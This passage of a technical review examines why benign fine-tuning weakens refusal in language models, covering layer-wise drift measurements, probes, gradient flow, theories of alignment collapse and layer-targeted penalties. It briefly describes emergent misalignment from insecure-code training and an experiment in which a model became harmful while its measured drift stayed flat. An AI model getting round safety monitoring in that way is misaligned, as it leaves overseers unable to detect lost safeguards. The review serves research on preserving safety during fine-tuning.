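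The table gives Zhu and colleagues' CKA distances (1 minus CKA) for the harmful prompts and for 300 harmless Alpaca prompts, and the ratio of the two distances. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Distance, harmful prompts | Distance, harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6 | 17% | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 |
| | 14 | 39% | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.87 |
| | 23 | 64% | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 |
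| | 30 | 83% | 0.407 | 0.332 | 1.22 |
| | 35 | 97% | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 |
| 7B | 6 | 21% | 0.059 | 0.044 | 1.33 |
| | 12 | 43% | 0.089 | 0.089 | 1.00 |
| | 17 | 61% | 0.220 | 0.147 | 1.50 |
| | 24 | 86% | 0.263 | 0.377 | 0.70 |
| | 27 | 96% | 0.326 | 0.424 | 0.77 |

In both models, the distance on harmful prompts is largest at the last layer. This is good evidence that hidden states change most in the late layers. Growing vector length cannot explain this result, because CKA ignores the overall scale of the hidden states.

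At the last layer, the change on harmless prompts was about as large as the change on harmful prompts in the 3B model, and larger in the 7B model. The change on harmful prompts was largest relative to the change on harmless prompts at layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model and layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model. From layer 21 to the end of the 7B model, the change on harmful prompts was 0.70 to 0.91 times the change on harmless prompts. Zhu and colleagues interpret the change in those last layers as mainly adaptation to the new task.

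The two peaks stay within the same bands when measured by subtraction instead of a ratio, which can exaggerate small differences. The harmful distance minus the harmless distance is largest at layer 23 in the 3B model (0.101) and layer 18 in the 7B model (0.077). LARF, a quite different method that scales one layer at a time, also selected layer 18 as the most important for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That layer is a little over 60% of the way through the model.

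The ratio may not isolate the effect of harmfulness. HEx-PHI and Alpaca also differ in topic and wording, so some of the extra change may come from the style of the HEx-PHI prompts. Comparing two sets of harmless prompts in the same way would show how far the ratio departs from 1 without any difference in harmfulness.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest why reasoning data would affect refusal. At each layer, they computed a reasoning direction, which runs from incorrect solutions to correct ones, and compared it with their safety direction, which runs from compliance to refusal. After correcting for the uneven spread of hidden states, they found a negative cosine similarity between the two from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7B model. Shifting hidden states towards better reasoning in those layers would therefore tend to shift them away from refusal.

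The directions are only weakly opposed in the highlighted layer bands, where their similarity averages about −0.13. In the 7B model, the opposition is much stronger at layers 25 to 27, where the similarity reaches −0.75, but harmless prompts changed more than harmful ones in those layers. So the opposed directions may help explain why refusal declines, but they don't predict at which layers harmful prompts change most.

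### Recognising harm and refusing it

Zhu and colleagues then trained two kinds of linear probe at each layer. A harm probe separated the HEx-PHI prompts from the Alpaca prompts. Its accuracy was 0.98 in both models before fine-tuning and stayed at about that level afterwards. A refusal probe used only the harmful prompts and predicted which of them the model would refuse. Before fine-tuning, in the bands of layers where the representations of harmful prompts changed most, it did better than always guessing "refuse". After fine-tuning, it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure in deciding whether to refuse rather than in recognising harm.

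They also write in their introduction that the refusal rate fell from over 90% to chance level. That matches the probe's results, but the fine-tuned models still refused about 80% and 75% of the harmful prompts.

Harm recognition plausibly survives fine-tuning, but the test was easy because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so wording alone may separate many of them. Zhu and colleagues also trained new probes for the fine-tuned models, which can fail to detect a shift that causes errors in the model's own later layers.

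The evidence about the refusal decision is weaker. The original 3B model fulfilled only about 26 of the 300 prompts, so always guessing "refuse" is right 91.7% of the time. The probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, where its accuracy was 92.3%, a difference of about two prompts.

The probe may also have failed because fine-tuning changed how the models answer. The original models never wrote thinking traces, but after fine-tuning, the 3B model wrote them for 46% of the harmful prompts and the 7B model for 60%. About 40% of the answers with a trace were harmful, compared with 2% and 4% of the answers without one. More than nine in ten harmful answers therefore followed a trace, and two thirds of those traces mentioned safety or ethics.

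The refusal probe reads the last token of the prompt. If a model decides whether to comply only later, in its thinking trace, a probe at that position would fail even if no layer had lost the ability to represent the decision. The 14B model's results are consistent with this explanation. After similar training, it almost never produced thinking traces, it did not become less safe, and the refusal probe became slightly more accurate.

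### Which way hidden states move, and which layers matter for the new task

A distance measures how far hidden states have moved but not in which direction. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) examines the direction by comparing three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the base model, its aligned version, and the aligned version after further training on code with security flaws. Earlier research had found that this kind of training caused harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

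At each layer, Giordani subtracted the base model's average hidden state from the aligned model's and treated the difference as an alignment direction. Projecting each version's hidden states onto this direction shows how far it has moved from the base model towards the aligned one. The insecure-code model stayed close to the aligned model in the early layers, began to diverge in the middle, and approached the base model in the deeper layers.

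Late drift in this model therefore looks like a partial return to the state before alignment. The change could have begun in the middle layers, so the result does not show that the late layers cause it. The direction includes everything that instruction training changed, such as style and format, so it is not specific to safety. Giordani also measured it on examples of insecure code. The training data were not benign, so ordinary fine-tuning may have a different effect.

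A different test points to much earlier layers. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five chat models on five ordinary datasets, including Alpaca. To find which fine-tuned layers matter most for the new task, they restored the original weights in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured the loss on that task. A high loss means that the model depends heavily on what those layers learned during fine-tuning. The ranking of layers was similar across datasets.

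Liu and colleagues could predict this ranking before any fine-tuning by using CKA to compare each layer of the original model with its neighbours. A low score means that the model's representation of the prompts changes rapidly at that layer. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the representation changes fastest at layers 8 to 14 of 32 and changes little after layer 15. Restoring the original weights did the most damage at layers with low scores. The rank correlation between the CKA score and the loss was between −0.83 and −0.88 in this model, and between −0.51 and −0.97 across all five models.

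Layers 8 to 14, at 25 to 44% of depth, nearly match the safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues reported for this model (6 to 14). Benign fine-tuning may therefore make its most important changes close to where refusal begins to form, and the effects may accumulate towards the output. That would reconcile this result with the late drift in Qwen2.5, though Liu and colleagues measured loss on the new task, not refusal. Their test may also favour earlier layers, because restoring one of them gives every later layer an input it was not fine-tuned to handle.

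### Whether drift predicts lost refusal

Hossain and colleagues found that models and prompts with more drift did not show more loss of refusal, which counts against the idea that late drift caused the loss. Their main counterexample is WildGuard, whose refusal rate fell from 35% to 5% even though it had the lowest safety drift of the three guard models.

This example is weaker than it looks, because raw distances are not comparable between models whose hidden states differ in length. WildGuard's cosine similarity of 0.30 means its hidden states rotated by about 73 degrees. If their length did not change, they moved by about 1.2 times that length. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for LlamaGuard, so WildGuard drifted almost as much relative to the length of its hidden states.

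Hossain and colleagues recommend CKA and the Fisher score as better predictors of safety than drift, but their results for the two models without suspicious zeros do not support this. CKA was 0.83 for both LlamaGuard, whose refusals rose, and WildGuard, whose refusals fell. WildGuard's Fisher score moved in the wrong direction.

For each harmful prompt, Zhu and colleagues averaged the displacement along the safety direction over the band of layers they had identified, and compared it with the change in the answer's harmfulness score. The rank correlation was 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. Based on the squared correlations, displacement accounts for about 23% of the variation in rank in the 3B model and 8% in the 7B model.

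Those correlations cover only the 99 and 97 prompts whose scores changed. The other two thirds could be important, because any with a large displacement would show drift without a change in behaviour. The sign of the correlations is also ambiguous. Negative displacement means movement away from refusal, so if a positive score change means a more harmful answer, a positive correlation would contradict the researchers' conclusion. Their interpretation works if they subtracted the new score from the old one, but they do not say whether they did.

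Training the 7B model again with a penalty on displacement at layers 15 to 19 provides a stronger test. The share of harmful prompts the model fulfilled fell to 11.3%, slightly below the original model's 13.3%. The average displacement in the last three layers barely changed, at −104.35 compared with −103.97 without the penalty. The retrained model therefore still refused harmful prompts about as often as the original, even though these layers had the largest displacement in the network.

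In the 3B model, by contrast, a penalty on layers 20 to 26 reduced the average absolute displacement there from 0.47 to 0.09, but the model still fulfilled 18.7% of the harmful prompts. Low displacement in the layers where the representations of harmful prompts had changed most was not enough to restore refusal, at least while later layers were not penalized.

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can become harmful while its drift stays constant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 harmful examples and penalised the distance between its new and original hidden states at every layer. Between steps 120 and 480, the average drift stayed near 35, while the share of harmful answers to 1,000 unseen malicious requests rose from 12% to 59%. A model trained on a harmless task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, without the penalty drifted further than the harmful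 model.

Lu and colleagues found a similar result for the weights. When they penalised distance from the original weights instead, that distance fell from 0.90 at step 60 to 0.88 at step 600, while the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%.

The same amount of drift can therefore accompany very different behaviour. But this experiment is only indirect evidence about benign fine-tuning, since the model was trained on harmful answers with a penalty designed to limit drift. Averaging over layers could also hide an increase in drift at a few important layers and a decrease elsewhere.

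In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained on synthetic data and checked their findings on Llama models. They found that safety training changes feed-forward weights only minimally, and that these changes act mainly on unsafe inputs, moving them into a separate cluster. If such a small, specific change can create this separation, a similarly small one might undo it without adding much to average drift.

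The distance between harmful and harmless prompts may be a better warning sign than total drift from the original model. Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between the average hidden states of the two classes and divided it by the same distance in the original model. Across checkpoints from their mathematics and programming runs, this ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with the change in refusal (95% interval 0.54 to 0.92). Total drift kept growing throughout supervised fine-tuning, even while some of the behaviours they tracked partly recovered.

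Checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other, so that interval may understate the true uncertainty. Elcock and colleagues measured the ratio at only one layer per model, the one where the original model separated the two classes best. The correlation is therefore a reason to monitor class separation during fine-tuning, but it does not identify the layers where refusal is lost.

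## Why hidden states change most near the output

In both models that Zhu and colleagues measured, hidden states changed most at the last layer. This can happen even if every layer's weights change by the same amount, because small changes add up as a prompt passes through the network. Being close to the loss does not by itself make a layer's gradient larger, and in the design that most current language models use, early layers can receive larger gradients than late ones. This weakens the common explanation that late layers' weights change most because they are closest to the loss and so receive the largest gradients.

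### Gradient size, weight change and hidden-state change

A layer's weight change, the distance between its weights before and after training, need not match the size of its gradient or how far its hidden states drift. Hidden states can drift even at a layer whose own weights stay fixed. Billa froze the bottom half of each model's layers in one set of runs. In the 12-layer BERT-base, the hidden states at 25% of depth still moved by a Procrustes distance of 0.08, compared with 0.12 when every layer could change. The layers up to that point were frozen, so the movement must have started below them, presumably in the table of token vectors.

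### How the gradient reaches a layer

Most current language models normalise the input to each layer's computations but not the residual stream itself, a design called pre-normalisation. Treating a layer's attention and feed-forward parts as a single update $F_\ell$, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+F_\ell(\text{norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

If $h_{\ell-1}$ changes by a small vector $\delta$, the residual stream carries $\delta$ forward unchanged, and the layer's update changes by $J_\ell\,\delta$, where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of the update's partial derivatives with respect to its input. The hidden state $h_\ell$ therefore changes by $(I+J_\ell)\,\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

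Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SiameseNorm*, apply this step to every layer between $\ell$ and the output. For a model with $L$ layers, the gradient for layer $\ell$'s weights $\theta_\ell$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L}\,\Big[(I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})\Big]\,\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial\theta_\ell}$$

The left term is the gradient at the output, which is the same for every layer. The right term measures how strongly layer $\ell$'s weights affect that layer's output. A layer's distance from the loss affects the product only through the bracket, which contains 24 factors for layer 8 of a 32-layer model and none for layer 32.

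Those 24 factors need not shrink the gradient. If every $J$ were zero, the bracket would equal $I$, and the gradient would reach layer 8 unchanged. If each layer lengthened the gradient by 5% on its way back, it would be 3.2 times as long at layer 8 as at layer 32, and if each layer shortened it by 5%, it would be 0.29 times as long. In a network with random weights, the part each $J$ adds is on average at right angles to the gradient, so by Pythagoras' theorem the gradient gets slightly longer at every step towards the input.

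A lemma in *LAARA* (2026), a paper on dividing LoRA's capacity among layers, states the opposite, that gradients never get smaller towards the output. The proof assumes that no layer stretches a vector by more than a factor of $\beta\gamma$, where $\gamma$ limits the size of the weight matrices and $\beta$ limits the slope of the activation function. The conclusion follows only if this factor is at most 1. A residual connection changes the layer's Jacobian from $J$ to $I+J$, and the same assumptions then guarantee only that the layer stretches a vector by at most $1+\beta\gamma$, which is more than 1. The lemma therefore does not show how gradients change across layers in ordinary transformers, which have residual connections.

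### Gradients measured layer by layer

The idea that late layers receive larger gradients fits the original transformer design, which normalises the residual stream itself after each block, so backpropagation passes through a normalisation at every step. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculated that at the start of training, when the weights are random, gradients in this design should be large near the output and shrink towards the input. With pre-normalisation, they expected gradients of about the same size at every layer.

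Measurements on small translation models, with six encoder and six decoder layers, matched both predictions. When Xiong and colleagues varied the number of layers, the gradient of the last feed-forward matrix stayed at about 1.6 in the original design but fell with depth under pre-normalisation. It fell because the vectors in the residual stream get longer with each layer, and the final normalisation divides the gradient by roughly that length.

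Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) found in *NormFormer* that pre-normalised models can reverse the original pattern, with much larger gradients in the early layers than in the late ones. They recorded the gradients of one feed-forward matrix at five depths in a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter language model, and saw this pattern early in training. Xiong and colleagues had instead reported an even profile, perhaps because they measured a different kind of model before training had begun. Neither result shows larger gradients in the late layers of a pre-normalised model.

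These two studies trained models from scratch. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead measured gradients on harmful questions with harmful answers, as part of a defence called T-Vaccine. In a 32-layer model, the gradients were smaller in the last 10 layers than in the first 20. The paper concludes that the last layers matter less for safety, but it measured gradients with respect to hidden states, not weights, and the formula above suggests that such gradients may grow towards the input whatever the training data. Repeating the measurement on harmless data would show whether the difference between layers is related to safety.

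Models from 2025 and 2026 may behave differently, and recent measurements do not fully show whether their gradients grow from layer to layer. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) states that during pretraining, most of the total gradient length comes from the output matrix, which sits after all the layers and converts the last hidden state into token scores. A very large gradient there could make gradients appear to grow with depth even if they do not grow from one layer to the next.

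In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe gradients related to ordinary tasks as more pronounced from layer 15 onwards in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This is some evidence that gradients are larger in late layers. However, they chose those layers partly because earlier research linked late layers to task performance, and their comparison of gradient lengths doesn't include the layers below 15.

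Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, provide stronger evidence for a change near the output. They took 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and computed the gradient of each refusal's log-probability. For each weight matrix, they then averaged the products of these gradients:

$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\,g_i^\top$$

This matrix is the empirical Fisher information, and its largest eigenvalue is the average squared gradient along the direction where that average is greatest. Guo and colleagues call this value sharpness. When it is high, a small weight change in that direction can strongly affect the probability of refusing.

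Safety training lowered sharpness about 100-fold in most of the network. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 100 Alpaca examples. Sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the feed-forward output matrix of the last layer. In a control model trained on science questions, the same amount of fine-tuning raised the last layer's sharpness for correct answers only 1.2-fold.

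Sharpness also depends on how probable the refusal already is. When a model gives a refusal a probability near 1, the gradient is near 0, so the drop after safety training may only mean that the model had learned to refuse. The later rise may partly mean that refusals had become less likely. A change in refusal probability would not explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers and rose only at the end, so the depth pattern is still informative. But these are gradients of refusals, while the late-layer account concerns gradients of the new task's loss.

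In their guard-model paper, Hossain and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to task gradients. They report drift by layer, but they don't report gradients by layer either.

### From gradients to weight changes

Even an accurate gradient profile would not show how much each layer's weights change. *GRASS* (2026), a method for choosing which layers to train, uses each layer's average gradient length to measure its importance, because a small step of a given size affects the loss more in a layer with a larger gradient. But the optimiser determines the step size.

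AdamW and the older Adam keep two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient ($m$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$). Leaving aside weight decay, each step is

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, the ratio is about 1 for both, and both move by about $\eta$. If a gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ stays near zero and the weight hardly moves, however large the individual gradients are. Adam therefore responds more to the consistency of a gradient than to its size.

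*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The attention weights changed markedly more in the top layers, near the output. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA between the base and tuned versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average hidden state moved by less than 1 in most layers but by more than 12 at the end.

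This is good evidence that ordinary instruction tuning changes layers near the output most, but weaker evidence about why. Zhao and colleagues suggest that layers close to the loss have to change most, but they compared finished models and measured no gradients. Their weight score also leaves out the feed-forward matrices and measures absolute distance, so if the attention weights are larger in late layers, the same percentage change would produce a higher score there.

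A large change in a layer's weights also does not mean that training needs to change that layer. Zhao and colleagues trained OLMo2-7B on mathematics with LoRA applied only to the middle layers. Accuracy on a test of school-level word problems was about 10 percentage points higher than with LoRA in every layer. Training only the top fifth or only the bottom fifth of the layers made performance worse.

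### How changes add up across layers

Suppose fine-tuning changes the output of every layer by a vector of length $e$, and these vectors point in independent directions. They add up like the independent vectors that make hidden states longer with depth, so drift after $\ell$ layers is about $e\sqrt{\ell}$. Drift therefore doubles from $2.8e$ at layer 8 to $5.7e$ at layer 32, even though fine-tuning changed every layer equally. If all the vectors pointed the same way, drift would be $8e$ at layer 8 and $32e$ at layer 32. Real fine-tuning may fall between these cases. When the Jacobians are small, every layer receives nearly the same gradient from the output, so training should push the layers' outputs in similar directions.

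Later layers also react to the changes they receive. A change $\delta$ at layer 8 arrives at layer 32 as

$$(I+J_{32})(I+J_{31})\cdots(I+J_9)\,\delta$$

The same product carries the gradient back from layer 32 to layer 8. If each factor lengthens vectors by 5%, a change made at layer 8 is 3.2 times as long by layer 32, and the gradient at layer 8 is 3.2 times as long as at the output. Large early gradients and large late drift can therefore have the same cause, so the fact that hidden states move most at layer 32 is no reason to expect the largest gradients there.

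Accumulation explains why raw distances rise with depth, but it explains profiles adjusted for the length of the hidden states less well. If the hidden states also lengthen roughly as $\sqrt{\ell}$, as Xiong and colleagues calculated for pre-normalised models at the start of training, drift as a fraction of length stays about the same. In the trained 1.3-billion-parameter models of Li and colleagues, length grew almost exponentially with depth, so equal absolute changes at every layer would produce a relative drift that falls towards the output.

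Fine-tuning probably changes the outputs of late layers by a larger absolute amount than those of early layers, because late layers add longer vectors to the residual stream. But if every layer's output changed by 1% in an independent direction, the hidden state's relative drift would still be about 1% at every depth.

The rise in CKA distance that Zhu and colleagues measured therefore needs a further explanation. Later layers may amplify earlier changes, the changes may line up better than the outputs do, or late weights may change by a larger percentage. Billa tested the last possibility by controlling how much each layer's weights could change.

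### Billa's 240 fine-tuning runs

Billa fine-tuned 15 models in 240 runs. Nine small models, with 110 to 350 million parameters, provided most of the data. They included BERT-style models (which read text in both directions), GPT-style models (which predict the next token), and two non-transformer language models, Mamba and RWKV. The other six were GPT-style models from the OPT and Pythia families, with 1.3 to 6.9 billion parameters.

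Billa trained each small model on Wikipedia sentences with four or five objectives. Some were close to the original pretraining, such as predicting the next token or filling in missing words. Two others, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which Billa calls contrastive, train a model to produce useful vectors for whole sentences instead of predicting words. For each model and objective, Billa compared five ordinary training set-ups, including LoRA and freezing the bottom half of the network.

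The drift profile had a positive slope in 189 of these 190 standard runs, meaning that change rose towards the output. The exception was CodeGen, a model for writing code, which had a slope of −0.03 when trained on Barlow Twins with its normalisation weights frozen. All 12 standard runs on the larger models also had positive slopes. For next-token prediction, the slope stayed between 0.18 and 0.22 in OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

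Differences in learning rate between layers do not explain this result. One of the five set-ups reduced the learning rate by 5% for each layer further from the output, which left the bottom layer of a 12-layer model with 57% of the top layer's rate. But slopes were also positive in every run that used the same rate for all layers.

The result also counts against an explanation based only on gradient size. BERT normalises the residual stream after each block, while GPT-2 uses pre-normalisation. Research on training from scratch found that gradient size varies across layers in opposite ways in these two designs, yet fine-tuning changed hidden states more towards the output in both models.

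A positive slope does not always mean that the last layer changed most. When Billa trained Pythia-160m on SimCSE, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at 10% of depth, 1.18 at 40% and 0.57 at the last layer. The slope was still 0.42 because the first measurement was so low. This profile peaks well before the output, although Billa describes the profiles in the 189 runs as monotonic or nearly so.

The share of total CKA change at the last of the seven measured depths also varied by model, averaging 37 to 57% in the BERT-style models, 47% in Pythia, 56% in CodeGen, 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT. The extreme values may partly come from the measurement. Common software returns the last hidden state after a final normalisation, which gives every token's vector a similar length. At earlier layers, a few tokens with very long vectors can dominate the average and hide changes in the rest.

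Objectives that differed more from pretraining usually produced steeper slopes. Billa measured this difference before any fine-tuning by comparing the gradients of the two objectives at the last layer. The difference correlated positively with slope in eight of the nine small models, or in all nine with a different distance measure. By that logic, fine-tuning on data in an unfamiliar style might concentrate change near the output even if the data had no connection with safety.

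### Making every layer change equally

To test whether late hidden states move most because late weights do, Billa added a control called equal-step. After each AdamW step, it rescales the change in every layer so that

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}=0.001$$

Each layer's weight change is rescaled to 0.1% of the length of that layer's weights, without altering the direction of the change. If hidden states change more near the output because the weight changes there are larger, this rise should disappear after rescaling.

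The larger change near the output disappeared in some models and persisted in others. The table gives slopes under standard training and under equal-step training. In sequential models, a layer's feed-forward part works on the output of its attention part, while in parallel models both parts read the same input.

| Model | Design | Predicting words | Predicting spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
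| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

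In sequential models, 10 of the 12 slopes stayed positive, so hidden states can change more near the output without larger weight changes there. In parallel models, only CodeGen kept a clear positive slope, and only when it predicted words or spans.

The failures with SimCSE and Barlow Twins are harder to interpret. In GPT-style models, these objectives produce gradients close to zero in the early layers. The equal-step control enlarges the early layers' updates to match those of the other layers, so the early layers change a lot in directions that are mostly noise. The early change in these runs may therefore be an effect of the control and not of standard training.

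Equal-step also moved hidden states much further overall, although Billa chose a step size of 0.001 to keep the total change comparable with standard training. For word prediction, the distances summed over the seven depths were about twice as large as under standard training in GPT-2 and BERT, and five times as large in Pythia-160m. In Pythia, the distance at 40% of depth rose from 0.09 to 0.96. The flat slope in that model may therefore come from severe disruption of the middle layers, not from late layers losing an advantage they had under standard training. A smaller step size would help separate the two explanations.

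The difference between designs reversed in larger models. Billa repeated the equal-step control on next-token prediction with OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B. OPT's slope fell from 0.30 in the small version to 0.10, while the slope for Pythia, the parallel model, rose from 0.00 to 0.27. Billa concludes that hidden states change more towards the output for several reasons, and that the balance among these depends on architecture, objective and scale.

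The study has important limits as evidence about chat models losing their refusals. It did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and all its training text came from Wikipedia. Billa tested the equal-step control only on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and above 350 million only with next-token prediction. Zhao and colleagues partly address the first limit, because hidden states also changed most near the output in the instruction-tuned models they compared. But nobody has run the equal-step control on a chat model and then counted refusals.

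### Why benign updates affect safety at all

None of this explains why training on harmless data should affect refusal. A model has billions of weights, and refusal seems to be sensitive to only a small set of directions in weight space. If 1,000 of 8 billion directions matter for safety, a random update would, on average, have only one part in 8 million of its squared length along them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can reach these directions even if it starts out avoiding them. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, they approximate the loss of safe behaviour as

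$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for safe answers. The damage is large only along directions where $F$ has large eigenvalues. Their argument needs three conditions. Those sensitive directions must be few, the new task's gradient must be almost at right angles to them at the start, and the gradient must turn towards them as training proceeds.

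A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose $x$ improves the new task and $s$ controls refusal, both start at 0, and the task loss is $-x+c\,x\,s$. The gradient for $s$ is $c\,x$, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only $x$. After training for time $t$, $x$ is about $t$, and the gradient for $s$ has grown to about $c\,t$. Training has then moved $s$ by about $-c\,t^2/2$. If refusal worsens by $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, the damage is

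$$\tfrac12\,\lambda\left(\frac{c\,t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\lambda c^2t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law for early in training. This law would explain why refusals can seem stable and then disappear quickly. It would also mean that removing the harmful part of the first update is not enough, because later updates can point in a different direction.

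They describe the loss of safety as inevitable when the three conditions hold, but they tested only the first directly. Measuring how the gradient turns requires second derivatives, which they found too computationally demanding. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent in very small steps, not AdamW.

Springer and colleagues instead tested whether overlap with the sensitive directions predicts damage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, then measured overlap by multiplying each weight change by $F$ on both sides, as in the formula for $\Delta u$. The overlap score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones with full fine-tuning, but did not clearly separate them with LoRA. They write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 after two of their LoRA runs, compared with 1.11 before training.

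The theory does not give late layers a special role. Springer and colleagues found a similarly small number of sensitive directions in the feed-forward matrices at every depth.

Ham and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, in which harmless data pushes against safety from the first step. They derived a safety direction $v^\ell$ for each layer from the LoRA weights that result from safety training. Their Safety Gradient Score is the average component of the task gradients $g_i^\ell$ along that direction:

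$$S^\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_i^\ell\cdot v^\ell}{\lVert v^\ell\rVert+\epsilon}$$

They treat a negative score as a push away from safety. A training step moves against the gradient, so this is correct only if $g$ is the direction of the step rather than the gradient itself. This is plausible, because harmful training data also gave negative scores.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores were negative across layers 0 to 15 for both harmful examples and mathematical word problems. If the mathematics gradients have a substantial component against safety, training does not start at right angles to the sensitive directions, and damage grows with the square of training time instead of the fourth power. The score does not show how large this component is relative to the whole gradient, because it is not divided by the gradient's length. A long gradient can have a clearly negative score and still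 be almost at right angles to the safety direction.

Guo and colleagues doubt that such conflict is the main cause. They fine-tuned models on 100 benign examples chosen for high gradient conflict with safety, for low conflict, or at random, and safety collapsed to a similar degree each time. In some settings, the share of successful attacks rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Springer and colleagues found that the choice of examples can matter. With full fine-tuning, 100 Alpaca examples chosen by their gradients raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70 out of 5, while 100 random ones raised it to 1.76. Guo and colleagues may have trained hard enough to break safety with almost any examples, which would hide the effect of choosing different ones.

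The two gradient studies also differ on depth. Guo and colleagues found the sharpest rise in the last layer, and they report that copying hidden states between the safe and fine-tuned models had the greatest effect there. But copying hidden states that close to the output transfers the model's choice of first word regardless of which layer produced it. Ham and colleagues found negative scores across the first half of the network, where most experiments on Llama chat models place the start of refusal. They selected those layers because the contrast was clearest there. Scoring every layer during benign fine-tuning would test the late-layer account more directly.

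## Training penalties on chosen layers

To try to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning, a provider can train every layer but add a penalty to the loss for changing the hidden states of selected layers. In published results, the penalty did not always need to cover the late layers. When the training data were benign, penalizing layers 15 to 19 of a 28-layer model was enough to restore refusal. When the data included harmful answers, a penalty on the last layer worked, but penalties on the earlier layers tested did not.

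These experiments can show where a penalty works, but not where the damage starts, because the penalty's gradient also reaches the layers below.

### Fisher-weighted regularisation

Hossain and colleagues proposed a penalty to prevent the loss of refusals they had seen in guard models. Their method, Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularisation, penalises movement within the 32-direction safety subspace that they compute at each measured layer. The full loss is

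$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert \hat F_\ell\odot U_\ell\,(h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0))\big\rVert^2$$

where $U_\ell$ projects the movement onto the 32 directions, $\hat F_\ell$ holds one weight per direction, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The prompts $x$ are the 80 harmful and benign prompts that define the subspace, and $\lambda_t$ sets the strength of the penalty at step $t$.

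The weights are meant to protect the directions that matter most for safety. Fisher information would measure this with squared gradients, but the formula in the paper contains no gradient:

$$F_\ell=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(U_\ell\,h_\ell(x;\theta))^2\big]$$

This is the mean squared activation along each direction, so a direction gets a large weight if hidden states have large components along it, whether or not the model uses it to detect harm. Suppose every prompt has a component of 10 along one direction, and along a second direction harmful prompts have a component of +1 and benign prompts −1. The first direction gets 100 times the weight of the second, although only the second separates the classes. The loss squares the weights, so it penalises movement along the first direction 10,000 times as heavily.

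Hossain and colleagues scale the weights to average 1 within each layer before applying them, so every layer has the same average weight. They say the penalty suppresses drift most at 80 to 100% of depth because the weights are highest there, but a likelier reason is that the penalty squares raw distances, which tend to be larger near the output.

The penalty's strength is supposed to adapt to training. Every 20 steps, the method computes the cosine similarity $s_t$ between the gradient of the task loss and the gradient of the penalty. A negative value means that the two pull the weights in conflicting directions, and the strength should then rise. The method calculates a target of $\lambda(1-s_t/2)$ and moves 5% of the way towards it, which amounts to

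$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda\,(1-0.025\,s_t)$$

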